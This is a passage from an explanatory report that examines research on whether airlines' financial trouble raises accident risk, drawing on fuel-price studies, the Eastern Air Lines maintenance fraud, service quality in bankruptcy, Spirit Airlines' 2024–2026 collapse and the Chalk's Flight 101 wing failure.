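Pérez-Granja and colleagues come closest to providing an independent check. They sorted their quarterly data into four groups by profit margin and used their model to calculate the expected number of accidents in each.

| Profit margin | Expected accidents per quarter |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.046 |
| Medium-low | 0.200 |
| Medium-high | 0.212 |
| High | 0.081 |

This pattern probably has a different cause from the peak in accident rates that Madsen found near target, though it looks similar. The figures are accidents per airline, not per departure, and airlines with middling margins may fly more. Madsen's effect is also far too small to explain the gaps. Even the smallest gap between a middle group and an outer one would require margins about 125 percentage points from the target. Nor does a high margin mean an airline is above target, since one that always earns 15 percent is earning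 what it expects.

Pérez-Granja and colleagues also describe Madsen's result differently from BYU. They report that airlines below their targets had more accidents and airlines above had fewer, so accident rates would fall as profits rose instead of peaking near the target. BYU quotes Madsen directly, so its version is more likely to be right. The confusion may have arisen because researchers often code results below target as negative numbers. A positive coefficient then means that accidents increase as an airline climbs toward its target, but it is easily misread as meaning that they increase as the airline falls further below it.

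### Are airlines in deep trouble safer?

Madsen's result seems to contradict the theories of financing constraints and limited liability, which imply that airlines become more dangerous as they run out of money. However, an airline can be far below its target without being in financial distress. If its margin falls from 20 percent to 10 percent, it has missed its target badly but can still pay its debts easily. An airline that loses 5 percent of its revenue every year may be close to bankruptcy but exactly on target, if the target is based on its own past margins.

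If a is 0.5 in the formula and the example airline's margin drops from 5 percent to minus 5 percent and stays there, the airline is 10 points below its target in the first year. The target falls to 0 in the second year and to minus 2.5 percent in the third, so the gap shrinks to 5 points and then 2.5. The airline's expected accidents are 0.56 in the first year, 0.58 in the second and 0.59 in the third, and they keep rising toward 0.60. By Rose's estimate for all her airlines, expected accidents would instead rise to 0.66 and stay there as long as the losses lasted.

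The two accounts differ most on an airline's first bad year, when Rose's estimate implies that regulators should send inspectors at once and Madsen's implies that they should wait. Madsen suggested that regulators might concentrate on airlines close to their financial targets, and The Daily Universe reported that the FAA had taken an interest in his findings. His suggestion would be hard to follow if the target is an airline's recent profits, because most airlines are close to that target in most years.

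Some evidence suggests that managers become more careful about safety when profits are poor. Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve, of the business school INSEAD, studied how airlines around the world responded to accidents that destroyed an aircraft. Less profitable airlines were more likely to sell aircraft and replace them with models they considered more reliable, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent after such an accident, compared with 29 percent for those with high profits. Gaba and Greve argue that managers of weak airlines put survival first because another crash could force the airline to close.

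A struggling airline might also sell aircraft because it needs the cash, but that would not so easily explain Gaba and Greve's finding that less profitable airlines were most inclined to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was bad. Senior managers decide whether to buy safer aircraft after a crash, but INSEAD quotes Greve's warning that people lower down, who know less about the consequences, may still cut costs elsewhere when profits fall. Gaba and Greve accepted that airlines' safety records decline when profits are low, so their work supports Madsen's assumption about top managers but not his conclusion that airlines far below target are safer.

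### Companies with known targets

Researchers can observe one profit target for listed companies, the forecasts made by stock market analysts. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) compares how US companies performed relative to these forecasts with the injury rates at their workplaces. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), explains why managers care so much about meeting forecasts, giving the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22 percent when it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent.

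In one study, about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat their profit forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. OHS Insider's *New Study Finds that Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports a difference of 5 to 15 percent after controlling for other factors. Higher injury rates were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in spending that managers could easily postpone.

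This supports Madsen's idea that targets affect safety, and it does not depend on guessing what the target was. But Caskey and Ozel found the extra injuries only among companies that reached the forecast, rather than on both sides of it, even though companies that narrowly missed it were presumably under as much pressure as those that narrowly beat it. The most likely reason is that cutting corners helped those companies reach the forecast. If airlines behave the same way, accidents should be most common just above the target, but an estimated target is probably too rough to show this.

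Worker injuries also differ from aircraft accidents. A warehouse worker told to hurry may get hurt the same day, while a cut in pilot training may take years to contribute to a crash. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link where more workers belonged to unions, and US airlines are heavily unionized. Madsen expected the effect to be stronger in other industries because aviation is closely regulated. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, Caskey and Ozel's paper prompted several more studies of financial pressure and workplace safety, but for airlines, the evidence for a peak at the target still comes mainly from Madsen's study.

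## Does lack of money cause accidents? Fuel prices and safety spending

Even a reliable link between low profits and accidents would not show that lack of money causes accidents, because accidents also reduce profits. Rose reports that after a crash caused by pilot error, an airline pays about $10 million in extra insurance premiums, in 1990 dollars. If the example airline paid that in equal parts over five years, its operating margin would fall from 5 percent to 4.6 percent. That drop is much smaller than the usual variation in margins at the airlines she studied, so higher premiums alone cannot explain her result. Lost passengers may cost far more, though, and a crash probably hurts a small airline most, because one wrecked aircraft is a larger share of its fleet. The effect of accidents on profits would then be strongest at small airlines, where Rose also found the strongest link.

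Carrier fixed effects remove lasting differences in management, but new managers who run an airline badly could still cause both losses and accidents. Extra inspection of struggling airlines could hide a real link between financial distress and accidents.

An ideal experiment would give money to some airlines at random and compare their accidents with those of the other airlines. The closest real equivalent is an event that changes airlines' finances but that no airline caused. A rise in the price of jet fuel is a good candidate because fuel makes up 20 to 30 percent of airlines' operating expenses, and a crash or an incompetent manager at one airline cannot change the world price of oil.

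### Fuel prices and mishaps, 1990 to 2014

Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, compared fuel prices with the monthly number of accidents and serious incidents at all US Part 121 carriers combined. There were 1,628 from June 1990 to December 2014, and the median month had five. He took incidents only from the NTSB's database because airlines have more discretion over what they report to the FAA.

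He also included three measures of the wider economy. The interest rate on three-month Treasury bills affects what airlines pay to borrow. The VIX index measures how much investors expect share prices to swing over the next 30 days, and it tends to be high when companies find it hard to raise money. The third measure was industrial output. His main equation, leaving out the control variables, is

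expected mishaps = exp(a + 0.83 × F + 0.11 × R + 0.23 × V + 0.70 × P + other terms)

All four economic measures are from three months earlier. F is the one-month change in the logarithm of the fuel price, R and V are the logarithms of the interest rate and the VIX, and P is the monthly growth in output. The other terms include the previous month's mishaps, changes in the number and length of flights, and a time trend.

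Stamolampros estimates that a 10 percent rise in the fuel price within a month raises expected mishaps three months later by 8 to 9 percent, or by about 0.45 in a typical month. The elasticity is 0.83, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 2 to 14 percent. Doubling the VIX is associated with 18 percent more mishaps, and doubling the interest rate with 8 percent more. Output had no significant effect, but the estimate is so imprecise that 1 percent growth in a month could be associated with anything from 7 percent fewer mishaps to 9 percent more.

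The equation uses the change in the fuel price, not its level. If the price jumps by 10 percent and stays there, mishaps should therefore rise three months later, stay high for one month, and then return almost immediately to normal. But airlines are short of money for as long as fuel stays expensive, so if that shortage made them less safe, mishaps should stay high too.

The effect is also small in total. Stamolampros counts 35 months with a price shift of 10 percent. Even if all 35 were rises, 0.45 extra mishaps after each would add up to about 16 in more than 24 years, or 1 percent of all mishaps. Larger rises would add more, but price falls should prevent some.

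### Why three months?

Stamolampros chose a three-month delay partly because an earlier study found that airlines adjust capacity within three to six months of a shock. He also ran the comparison with shorter delays. The table gives these estimates, with standard errors in brackets, from a version without the term for the previous month's mishaps.

| | Same month | One month earlier | Two months earlier | Three months earlier |
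|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in fuel price | −0.14 (0.26) | −0.54 (0.32) | +0.07 (0.36) | +0.87 (0.32) |
| Interest rate | +0.11 (0.04) | +0.12 (0.04) | +0.13 (0.04) | +0.13 (0.04) |
| VIX | +0.32 (0.09) | +0.26 (0.08) | +0.26 (0.08) | +0.27 (0.08) |

Only the three-month estimate for fuel is significant. Chance alone would produce an estimate that far from zero less than one time in 100, but with four delays tested, the probability that at least one would be that far from zero is nearer one in 40. That is still fairly good evidence that something happens after three months. But mishaps were lower one month after a price rise, and the four estimates add up to 0.27 with a standard error of roughly 0.6, so a rise in fuel prices may have delayed some mishaps without adding any. This calculation is rough because it treats price changes in successive months as unrelated.

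Another weakness of Stamolampros's main equation is that it controls for the change in monthly departures but not for their number, which ranged from about 470,000 to more than a million over the period. He therefore ran a version that measures mishaps per departure. In that version, the fuel estimate at three months fell to 0.71, still significant at the 5 percent level, but the four fuel estimates added up to slightly less than zero. The interest rate estimate fell by half and was no longer significant.

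The interest-rate result was doubtful anyway. Because the equation uses logarithms, it predicts 28 percent more mishaps whether rates rise from 0.01 to 0.1 percent or from 0.5 to 5 percent, though the first rise is too small for any airline to notice. Treasury bill rates were close to zero for several years after 2008, so those years probably had a large influence on the estimate.

The time of year may explain some of the fuel result. Thunderstorms and turbulence are worse in summer, and fuel prices often rise in spring, but the equation has no terms for the seasons. The estimate for flight length is a hint that this matters. A 1 percent increase in the average flight, about seven miles, goes with more than 8 percent more mishaps, compared with about half a percent by Rose's estimate. Flight length probably reflects something else that changes from month to month, such as summer schedules.

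The most consistent result is for the VIX, which is significant at every delay and in both versions of the equation. Because the VIX can stay high for months at a time, the similar estimates across delays do not show how long any effect takes.

### Management decisions or staff morale?

Stamolampros then asked how a worse economy might lead to more mishaps. Managers might cut spending on safety, or worried and overworked staff might make more mistakes.

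Both explanations are more plausible because the economy affects airlines' finances. In quarterly accounts for 25 US airlines, a 10 percent rise in fuel prices was followed by a profit margin about 0.9 percentage points lower in the next quarter. Cash flow also fell, and airline bankruptcies rose by about a quarter. This is the most secure part of the study, because the estimates agree across several measures and there is little doubt about the direction of cause.

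The drop in profit is too small to explain the 8 percent rise in mishaps that Stamolampros found. Rose's estimate for all the airlines she studied implies that a profit margin 0.9 points lower would mean about 0.9 percent more accidents, and her largest estimate for small airlines implies about 2.6 percent more. Either Stamolampros's estimate is too high, which is possible given the low end of its range, or fuel prices also affect safety in ways that have little to do with profits.

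To measure management decisions, he used airlines' violations of workplace health and safety rules, as recorded by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces those rules. He divided each month's violations by the number of inspections to adjust for months when OSHA inspected more often. Randall Filer and Golbe, whose early study of airlines found no link between profits and accidents, had argued in 2003 that violations reflect a company's safety decisions better than accidents do, since accidents depend so much on luck. To measure morale, he used 2,718 reviews that airline employees posted between 2008 and 2014 on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. He compared each review with the average for the same airline.

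Violations per inspection rose after increases in fuel prices and interest rates. Employees were less satisfied after interest rates or the VIX rose, but fuel prices had no significant effect on their satisfaction.

He linked these results to mishaps using instrumental variables, a method for separating cause from coincidence. He first predicted each month's violations from fuel prices and interest rates alone. Mishaps were more common when predicted violations were higher, and the estimate was 3.7 standard errors from zero. He did the same for employee satisfaction, using interest rates, the VIX and output as predictors, but the estimate was not significant. He concluded that the economy affects safety mainly through managers' decisions.

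This comparison is weaker than it sounds. The test of violations covers 286 months and the test of morale only 80. The morale estimate has the expected sign, with more mishaps when employees are less satisfied, but it is too imprecise to rule out a very large effect. A significant result for violations and an insignificant one for morale do not show that the two routes differ. The reviews also come only from employees who chose to write them, and a baggage handler's opinion of the company is a poor guide to how tired its pilots are.

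The method also assumes that fuel prices and interest rates affect mishaps only through what the violations measure. Stamolampros could partly test this because he had two predictors. Roughly speaking, if the assumption holds, the effect of fuel prices on mishaps divided by their effect on violations should equal the same ratio for interest rates. The ratios are about 0.6 and 0.9, and the difference was not significant in the formal test. But the ratios could also match if expensive fuel and loans led airlines to neglect something else, and violations merely rose at the same time.

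Workplace violations are only loosely related to flying. OSHA's inspectors look for hazards to employees, such as unguarded machinery or unsafe ladders. An airline that neglects these may also neglect its aircraft, but nobody has shown that here. The VIX had the most consistent link with mishaps but no significant link with violations, so even if managers' decisions explain the effect of fuel prices, they do not obviously explain the effect of the VIX.

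Fuel prices could also affect safety at airlines with plenty of money. When fuel is expensive, every airline has a reason to carry less of it, because a heavier aircraft burns more. Stamolampros points out that smaller reserves leave pilots with fewer choices if they have to divert. Tony Tyler, then head of IATA, denied in 2014 that any airline would take risks to save fuel. If some did, the cause would be the price of fuel and not a shortage of money, so a loan would not make those airlines safer. Other responses to expensive fuel, such as retiring old aircraft that burn more of it, might reduce mishaps.

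### Rose's industry totals

Rose looked for a link in the industry's total number of accidents before Stamolampros did. In her 1987 paper, she fitted a trend to the yearly totals for large scheduled airlines from 1955 to 1986. Accidents per departure fell by 6.4 percent a year, and the yearly number of accidents after 1978 was about 30 percent below trend.

Less profitable years had slightly fewer accidents, but the difference was not statistically significant. This held whether she counted all accidents, fatal accidents or accidents per departure, and whether she used the previous year's profit margin or the current one. When she estimated separate effects for the periods before and after deregulation, she had so few years after deregulation that she could rule out almost nothing.

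These results hardly conflict with Stamolampros's. By his estimate, if the fuel price doubled steadily over a year, mishaps that year would rise by about 5 percent. Rose notes that large airlines were having 15 to 25 accidents a year, so a rise of that size would mean about one more accident. A yearly total of 20 would typically vary by four or five through chance alone.

Fuel prices are better evidence than industry profits of whether lack of money causes accidents. Airlines earn more in a boom, but airports are also busier then, and airlines may have to hire less experienced pilots. Accidents could therefore rise with profits even if money makes airlines safer. Fuel prices partly share this problem because booms also raise the price of oil, but Stamolampros controlled for output and for changes in the number of flights.

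If fuel prices raise mishaps because some airlines can't afford to stay safe, the increase should come from the financially weaker airlines. Rose's and Stamolampros's industry totals can't show whether it did, because they don't separate accidents by airline.

### From finances to safety spending to accidents

Rose left safety investment out of her 1990 equation because she lacked good data, but she wrote that if finances really affect safety, they should have a similar effect on safety investment.

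Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013), in *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry*, tested for that effect. They modelled safety investment as the link between an airline's financial condition and its risk of accidents, and allowed accidents to affect investment in return. In outline, such a model has two equations:

safety investment = a + b × finances + c × accident risk

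accident risk = d + e × safety investment + f × finances

The number c is needed because an airline that has had accidents may respond by spending more on safety. Suppose two similar airlines each spend $60 million a year on maintenance, and one raises its spending to $70 million after a run of accidents. A comparison would show that the airline with higher spending had more accidents, even if the extra money was making it safer.

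Rose found in 1987 that airlines with high maintenance spending had more accidents. This may be because accidents lead airlines to spend more on maintenance. Rose had assumed that accidents did not affect maintenance, which she admitted was not very plausible, but she had found no good way to avoid the assumption.

Wang and colleagues found that safety investment reduces the risk of accidents, so e is negative, and that accident risk also affects investment. Dionne and colleagues similarly found that Canadian airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents. However, Wang and colleagues found no sign that financial condition affects either investment or accident risk, so b and f could both be zero.

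Substituting the first equation into the second gives the total effect of finances on accident risk:

(f + e × b) / (1 − e × c)

If b and f are both zero, the total effect is zero, however much safety investment helps. Rose's equation, which leaves out investment, estimates roughly this total, and she found that it was not zero. The two studies therefore disagree about whether there is a total effect, as well as about the mechanism.

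Several things could explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues studied 1991 to 2008, a later period than Rose's, and closer inspection in those years may have kept struggling airlines from cutting back. As in the early studies, failing to find an effect is also weak evidence that none exists. And spending is a crude measure of safety, because an airline can spend the same amount on maintenance while it shortens training or schedules tired crews.

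To separate the effect of investment on accidents from the effect of accidents on investment, researchers using the two-equation method need a variable that changes one without directly changing the other. Such a variable is hard to find, because almost anything that leads an airline to spend more on maintenance, such as an ageing fleet, is also likely to affect its accidents. If they choose badly, the estimates of both effects will be wrong.

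There is good evidence that expensive fuel hurts airlines' finances, and reasonable evidence that spending on safety prevents accidents. But the link between the two, that airlines short of money spend less on safety, is mostly an assumption. The early studies of maintenance budgets found no sign of it. The main evidence for it is the rise in workplace violations, which concern workplace safety rather than flight safety.

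Fuel hedging could provide a better test. Many airlines sign contracts that fix the price of some of their fuel in advance, and they differ widely in how much they cover. When the price jumps, an airline that has hedged most of its fuel loses much less money than one that has hedged none. If lack of money causes accidents, the unhedged airline should cut its spending on safety and later have more mishaps. The comparison would also help separate a shortage of money from the price itself, because both airlines would still save money by carrying less fuel. A hedged airline can usually profit from the fuel it doesn't use. The comparison would be imperfect because airlines under financial pressure hedge less or not at all, according to research Stamolampros cites. He recommends that regulators consider requiring a minimum level of hedging, but his data combine all the airlines and cannot show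 whether hedged airlines were safer.

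## Safety and service at airlines in bankruptcy

There is little statistical evidence that airlines neglect their aircraft when they run short of money, but Eastern Air Lines, a large airline in financial trouble, admitted to falsifying its maintenance records. Eastern was one of the six large airlines in Rose's study, which found no significant link between profits and accidents for that group. It spent its last 22 months in Chapter 11, flying while it renegotiated its debts, and closed in January 1991.

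### Eastern Air Lines

Eastern's maintenance problems began well before its bankruptcy. In March 1986, after a two-month investigation, the FAA announced a $9.5 million fine, nearly five times the previous record. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Eastern Agrees to Pay Record Fine*, the agency alleged that Eastern had postponed maintenance, failed to make inspections or repairs that the FAA had ordered, and flown aircraft without required equipment. Eastern agreed to pay $1 million at once and the rest by the end of 1989. The FAA's administrator said he was confident that the airline was safe.

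Two years after the fine, the federal government decided to inspect every aircraft in Eastern's fleet. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that managers blamed union pressure for the scrutiny and claimed that Eastern had one of the industry's best safety records. The pilots' union, which was suing Eastern over labor grievances, called the inspection long overdue.

In March 1989, Eastern's machinists went on strike, its pilots and flight attendants refused to cross the picket lines, and the airline filed for Chapter 11. The Roanoke Times (1990) reported that traffic and revenue fell sharply, adding to Eastern's existing financial problems. In April 1990, the bankruptcy court took control from Eastern's owner, Frank Lorenzo's company Texas Air, and appointed Martin Shugrue as trustee to run the airline.

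That July, a federal grand jury indicted Eastern and several of its managers on 60 counts, the first criminal indictment of an airline. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Eastern Fliers Don't Seem Worried by Indictment*, the charges covered July 1985 to October 1989. Prosecutors alleged that Eastern had skipped required work on radar, landing gear and fuel systems and falsified records to hide it. US attorney Andrew Maloney told reporters that the motive was to keep aircraft flying, since "an airline only makes money with planes in the air" (Roanoke Times, 1990). Eastern may not have lost many passengers over the indictment. An Atlanta-area travel agent told the Los Angeles Times that most of her customers ignored such news as long as fares were cheap.

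It is less clear how many of Eastern's alleged maintenance violations happened during the bankruptcy. Shugrue said the violations came before the strike and the filing, and an FAA spokesman said that Eastern's practices at the time complied with the rules. But the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported on an affidavit alleging that supervisors in Atlanta and Miami had routinely faked repair records from 1987 until November 1990. Most of the alleged violations came before the strike, though this does not show that Chapter 11 made Eastern more careful. Eastern flew less afterwards, so it had fewer repairs to fake, and with the union machinists gone, fewer people may have been willing to report faked records.

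In July 1990, Shugrue was prepared to have Eastern admit fraudulent maintenance and record-keeping but not conspiracy, partly because of how a conspiracy plea might look to the public. In March 1991, after it had stopped flying and had no passengers left to lose, Eastern admitted the conspiracy and six counts of falsifying records, and prosecutors dropped the other 53 charges. The Los Angeles Times' *Eastern to Admit It Falsified Repair Data* reported that the government might never collect the $3.5 million fine, because Eastern was in liquidation and the fine was an unsecured claim, one with no specific assets behind it. A fine is a weak deterrent for an airline that may not survive to pay it. The newspaper also reported that the agreement ruled out prosecuting individuals, but some prosecutions evidently went ahead, since *Memorandum and Order*, a later order by a federal judge, Glasser,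 concerns a 29-count indictment over falsified Eastern records in New York and Atlanta.

The Roanoke Times (1991) reported that there was no evidence that the missed maintenance had caused any accidents. In January 1990, an Eastern Boeing 727 landing at Atlanta hit a small business aircraft that was still on the runway, killing the smaller plane's pilot, but the NTSB blamed air traffic control.

Even a complete list of Eastern's accidents would show little about its safety in bankruptcy. Eastern had 279,793 scheduled flights in 1990, according to the aviation blog AirlineReporter. At the early-1980s rate of 3.42 accidents per million departures, that many flights would produce about one accident on average, or about two if Eastern had become twice as dangerous. An airline that averages one accident a year will have at least two in about one year out of four, and an airline that averages two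 will have one or none in about four years out of ten.

The case shows that an airline can hide missed maintenance from the FAA for years, even after a record fine, but not that losing money was the reason. Profitable airlines also lose revenue when they ground aircraft, and no one carried out a similar investigation of airlines with better finances. The Los Angeles Times' *Win Could Hurt Eastern Strikers* (1990) reported that the indictment echoed complaints the unions had long made. Similar conduct at an airline with better labor relations might never have reached a grand jury.

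### Baggage and delays before and during Chapter 11

In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (2011, published in *Management Science* in 2013), Phillips and Sertsios compared service, but not safety, at airlines in distress and in bankruptcy. They followed 21 US airlines by quarter from 1997 to 2008. Eight of the airlines filed for Chapter 11, US Airways twice, and the eight spent a total of 59 quarters in it.

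They used two measures of quality. The first was the number of bags per 1,000 passengers that the airline lost, damaged or delayed, or that had items stolen. The second was the share of flights at least 15 minutes late multiplied by the average delay of those flights. They took the inverse of each measure so that a higher number meant better service.

To measure financial distress, they estimated each airline's probability of default in the next quarter from its debt and share price. A simplified version of the formula is

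distance to default = [ln((E + F) / F) + r − σ²/2] / σ

E is the market value of the shares, F is the debt, r is the recent return on the shares, and σ measures how much the value of the whole company typically varies in a quarter. The probability of default is the chance that a value drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one falls at least the calculated distance below the average. If σ is 15 percent and r is zero, the example airline, with $30 million in shares and $400 million in debt, has a distance of about 0.4 and a probability of default of about 34 percent. With $330 million in shares and only $100 million in debt, its probability of default would be practically zero.

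The measure is better for ranking airlines than for predicting bankruptcies. It averaged 13.8 percent over 586 airline-quarters, which implies about 81 defaults, but the airlines filed for bankruptcy only nine times.

Poor service can also cause distress by driving passengers away, so Phillips and Sertsios estimated four equations together:

quality = h(default probability, passengers, airport congestion)

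fare = g(default probability, passengers, congestion, fuel cost, fuel efficiency, flight length)

passengers = f(default probability, fare, congestion, competition, local income, unemployment)

default probability = j(fare, passengers, congestion, recoverable assets)

Each equation also includes carrier fixed effects and a separate term for each quarter. Fare means the average price per mile.

Phillips and Sertsios used recoverable assets, the share of an airline's assets that creditors could expect to get back if it closed, to separate the effect of distress on service from the reverse effect. An airline that owns many aircraft can borrow more against them, which makes it more likely to default later, but owning them should not directly change how many bags it loses.

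To study bankruptcy, the researchers replaced the default probability with a variable equal to one in Chapter 11 and zero otherwise. They compared the 59 bankrupt quarters with 133 quarters in which an airline outside bankruptcy had a default probability above 10 percent. The default probability averaged 60 percent in those 133 quarters, so they also used that figure to illustrate the effect of distress. The table shows what their estimates imply.

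| | Healthy | In distress | In Chapter 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled bags per 1,000 passengers | 5.8 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Average delay of late flights, in minutes | 52 | 65 | 43 |
| Average fare per mile (healthy = 100) | 100 | 75 | 69 |

Airlines' service got worse in financial distress and recovered in bankruptcy. All four changes were significant at the 5 percent level. When Phillips and Sertsios estimated the effects of distress and bankruptcy together, bankrupt airlines handled bags significantly better than healthy ones and were about as punctual.

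The size of these effects is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for distress runs from about half an extra mishandled bag per 1,000 passengers to about four. The results also depend heavily on recoverable assets. When Phillips and Sertsios assumed that service and fares did not affect an airline's distress, the estimated effect of distress on quality shrank and was no longer significant. They also made a simpler comparison of the same airlines across three periods: before distress, the year before filing, and bankruptcy. It shows the same pattern for bags, but the changes are only about a quarter to a third as large.

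Recoverable assets could affect service in other ways. For example, an airline that has bought aircraft to expand quickly might struggle to handle its new passengers' bags. Phillips and Sertsios controlled for revenue growth, and their results held. They also point out that recoverable assets predict worse service in distress and better service in bankruptcy, so a direct effect on service would have to work in opposite directions to explain both results.

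The small number of bankrupt airlines is a harder problem to solve. Phillips and Sertsios repeated the punctuality analysis for individual routes, which gave them about 62,000 observations for bankruptcy. But an airline's problems affect all its routes at once, so its routes are not independent pieces of evidence. When they allowed for this, the standard error of the bankruptcy effect more than tripled. The effect was then significant only at the 10 percent level, and the effect of distress was no longer significant.

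### Why Chapter 11 might improve service

Chapter 11 stops most payments to creditors while the company reorganizes. If the example airline no longer had to pay $40 million a year in interest, it could spend its $25 million operating profit on staff, equipment and repairs. But the pause does not cover loans secured on aircraft, which Phillips and Sertsios describe as the main source of outside finance for US airlines' fleets, so an airline may get much less relief.

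Bankruptcy also makes new loans easier to get, because a judge can let the company borrow from lenders who will be repaid before its earlier creditors.

Filing can also change who loses if the airline takes risks. In the earlier example, cutting $20 million from maintenance and training raised the expected value of the shares by $15 million but reduced the value of the whole company by $10 million. In Chapter 11, creditors often exchange their debt for shares. If the lenders expected to own the whole company, they would expect to bear that $10 million loss, so they would have a reason to stop the cuts. Managers usually hope to keep their jobs after the reorganization, and they must convince the judge that the company can survive. Phillips and Sertsios argue that this gives managers more reason to win back customers than they had when default seemed close.

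This argument depends on the airline having a future. Managers may keep a hopeless airline flying because they would lose their jobs if it closed, and Phillips and Sertsios cite research suggesting that bankruptcy sometimes keeps companies going when they should close. Creditors who expect a liquidation care little about the airline's reputation, although they still want its aircraft in good enough condition to sell.

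Phillips and Sertsios also think their results count against the idea that distressed airlines cannot afford good service, because airlines do not need cash to cut fares. But a struggling airline might cut fares to fill seats quickly and still lack the money for staff and new baggage equipment.

### Would safety recover too?

Like the complaints that Graham and Bowes studied, baggage handling and punctuality are weak evidence about safety because passengers notice them. An airline trying to win back customers has much less reason to do extra inspections than to deliver bags on time. Creditors who expect to own the airline have a better reason to prevent crashes, because a crash would reduce the value of their shares.

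Phillips and Sertsios left accidents out of their study because accidents are so rare, and cited research by Rhoades and Waguespack that found a strong correlation between airlines' service and safety. That correlation supports using service as a rough guide to safety when comparing airlines, but it doesn't show that an airline becomes safer whenever its service improves. Sometimes the two conflict, because skipping a repair may be the quickest way to get a flight out on time. According to the affidavit, Eastern's supervisors faked records under that pressure to avoid delays.

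The recovery in service fits Madsen's finding that airlines far below their profit targets had fewer accidents, though many of those airlines may not have been near bankruptcy.

Counting accidents at bankrupt airlines would be more direct, but there are too few to tell us much. The 59 quarters in Phillips and Sertsios's data amount to about 15 airline-years. If each airline made 500,000 departures a year, which is generous because some were small, we would expect about 25 accidents in total at a rate of 3.42 per million departures. A 10 percent higher rate would raise the expected number to between 27 and 28, but chance alone typically moves a count of 25 by about five.

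Even if we knew exactly how many accidents these airlines would have had outside bankruptcy, a researcher would need about 30 times as much flying to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent increase. With 25 expected accidents, the increase would have to be about 60 percent to have the same chance of being detected. Continental, America West and TWA were in Chapter 11 in the early 1990s, and American was from 2011 to 2013. If adding them doubled the amount of flying, the increase would still have to be about 40 percent. Fatal accidents would be even less useful, since only about three of the 25 would be fatal.

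At Rose's rate of 87 incidents per million departures, the same 15 airline-years would produce about 640 incidents, enough to detect a 10 percent increase about 70 percent of the time. But FAA guidance treats bankruptcy as a warning sign, so extra inspection could raise the number of reported incidents even if safety had not changed.

### Spirit Airlines, 2024 to 2026

Spirit Airlines, a low-fare carrier based in Florida, filed for Chapter 11 in November 2024 after losing more than $2.5 billion since the start of 2020. It left bankruptcy early in 2025 and filed again that August. It reported $8.1 billion in debts and $8.6 billion in assets in the second filing, according to Gulf News' *Spirit Airlines says it's going out of business after 34 years*. It cut almost 4,000 jobs and 200 routes in 2025.

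Spirit might have survived if it had reorganized more thoroughly in its first bankruptcy. In Law360's *How Spirit's 1st Bankruptcy Sowed The Seeds Of Its Collapse*, lawyers at Cleary argue that the airline mostly carried on as usual and avoided many of Chapter 11's strongest tools for changing how a company operates, which they think may have led to the second filing.

In February 2026, Spirit still expected to leave bankruptcy by early summer (Yamat, 2026, *Spirit Airlines CEO expects budget airline to exit its second bankruptcy process*). Then the Iran war pushed up the price of jet fuel. CBS News' *Spirit Airlines shutting down after failed effort at government rescue deal* reports that the company sought a $500 million federal bailout that would have given the government a 90 percent stake, but some bondholders opposed the deal. Spirit stopped flying on 2 May 2026. It blamed fuel prices,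 while the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the airline had been in serious trouble long before the war. Three days later, a judge approved its plan to close down and sell its assets.

In one of those sales, Google agreed to pay $10 million for Spirit's internal records to train artificial intelligence systems. According to ch-aviation's *US unions oppose Spirit-Google safety data sale*, pilots' unions and the airlines' trade association opposed including confidential safety information. The court approved the sale in November 2026 after Google agreed to stronger privacy protections (Wittenberg 2026, *Spirit's $10M Data Sale To Google Gets Bankruptcy Court OK*). Employees may be less willing to report mistakes if they think creditors could later sell the reports, which would make incident counts at bankrupt airlines even less reliable.

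While Spirit was still flying, WFTV's *Spirit Airlines faces uncertainty as federal officials monitor a possible industry shakeup* reported that the U.S. Department of Transportation was monitoring the airline because of concerns about travelers and airports. After the shutdown, the department described its efforts to help stranded passengers, limit fare increases, maintain routes and find jobs for Spirit's employees. These are economic concerns, while the FAA is responsible for safety oversight.

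There were some encouraging signs about maintenance at Spirit Airlines. After its second filing, Spirit announced that the court had let it keep paying wages and certain critical suppliers, which should have reduced the risk of losing mechanics or running short of parts. In February 2026, it also announced that it had won the FAA's highest award for maintenance technicians for the eighth year in a row (Spirit Airlines, 2026). The award recognizes training, so it suggests that Spirit had not cut that part of its safety spending. It is much weaker evidence that mechanics had enough time and parts to do their work properly.

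Spirit's two bankruptcies were also too short for its accident record to answer that question. Gulf News reports that Spirit carried about 1.7 million domestic passengers in February 2026. At 150 passengers a flight, that is about 11,000 flights a month. Even at the accident rate of the early 1980s, an airline of that size would average one accident in a little over two years, and the two bankruptcies lasted about a year in total.

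## Inspecting airlines that are short of money: the Chalk's Ocean Airways crash

If financial trouble makes some airlines more dangerous, the obvious remedy is to send them more inspectors. In April 2004, federal officials wrote to Chalk's Ocean Airways, a small seaplane company in Florida, about its weak finances. Twenty months later, one of its aircraft lost a wing shortly after leaving Miami, killing all 20 people on board. The NTSB found no evidence that inspectors had watched the company appreciably more closely between the letter and the crash.

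### The wing of Flight 101

Flight 101 took off from the Miami Seaplane Base at about 2:38 p.m. on 19 December 2005, bound for Bimini in the Bahamas with two pilots and 18 passengers. The aircraft, a Grumman Turbo Mallard flying boat built in 1947, lost its right wing about a minute later.

According to the NTSB's *In-flight Separation of Right Wing* (2007), metal fatigue had been weakening the wing for years. A fatigue crack grows a little with each take-off, landing or gust until the remaining metal cannot carry even an ordinary load. A stringer, one of the long stiffeners under the wing's skin, broke first. The skin beside it then took on more load and developed a crack about 16 inches long, which put more load on the rear spar, one of the wing's main beams. A crack in the spar grew from 0.07 to 0.44 inches in about 11 flights, and the wing failed in normal flight.

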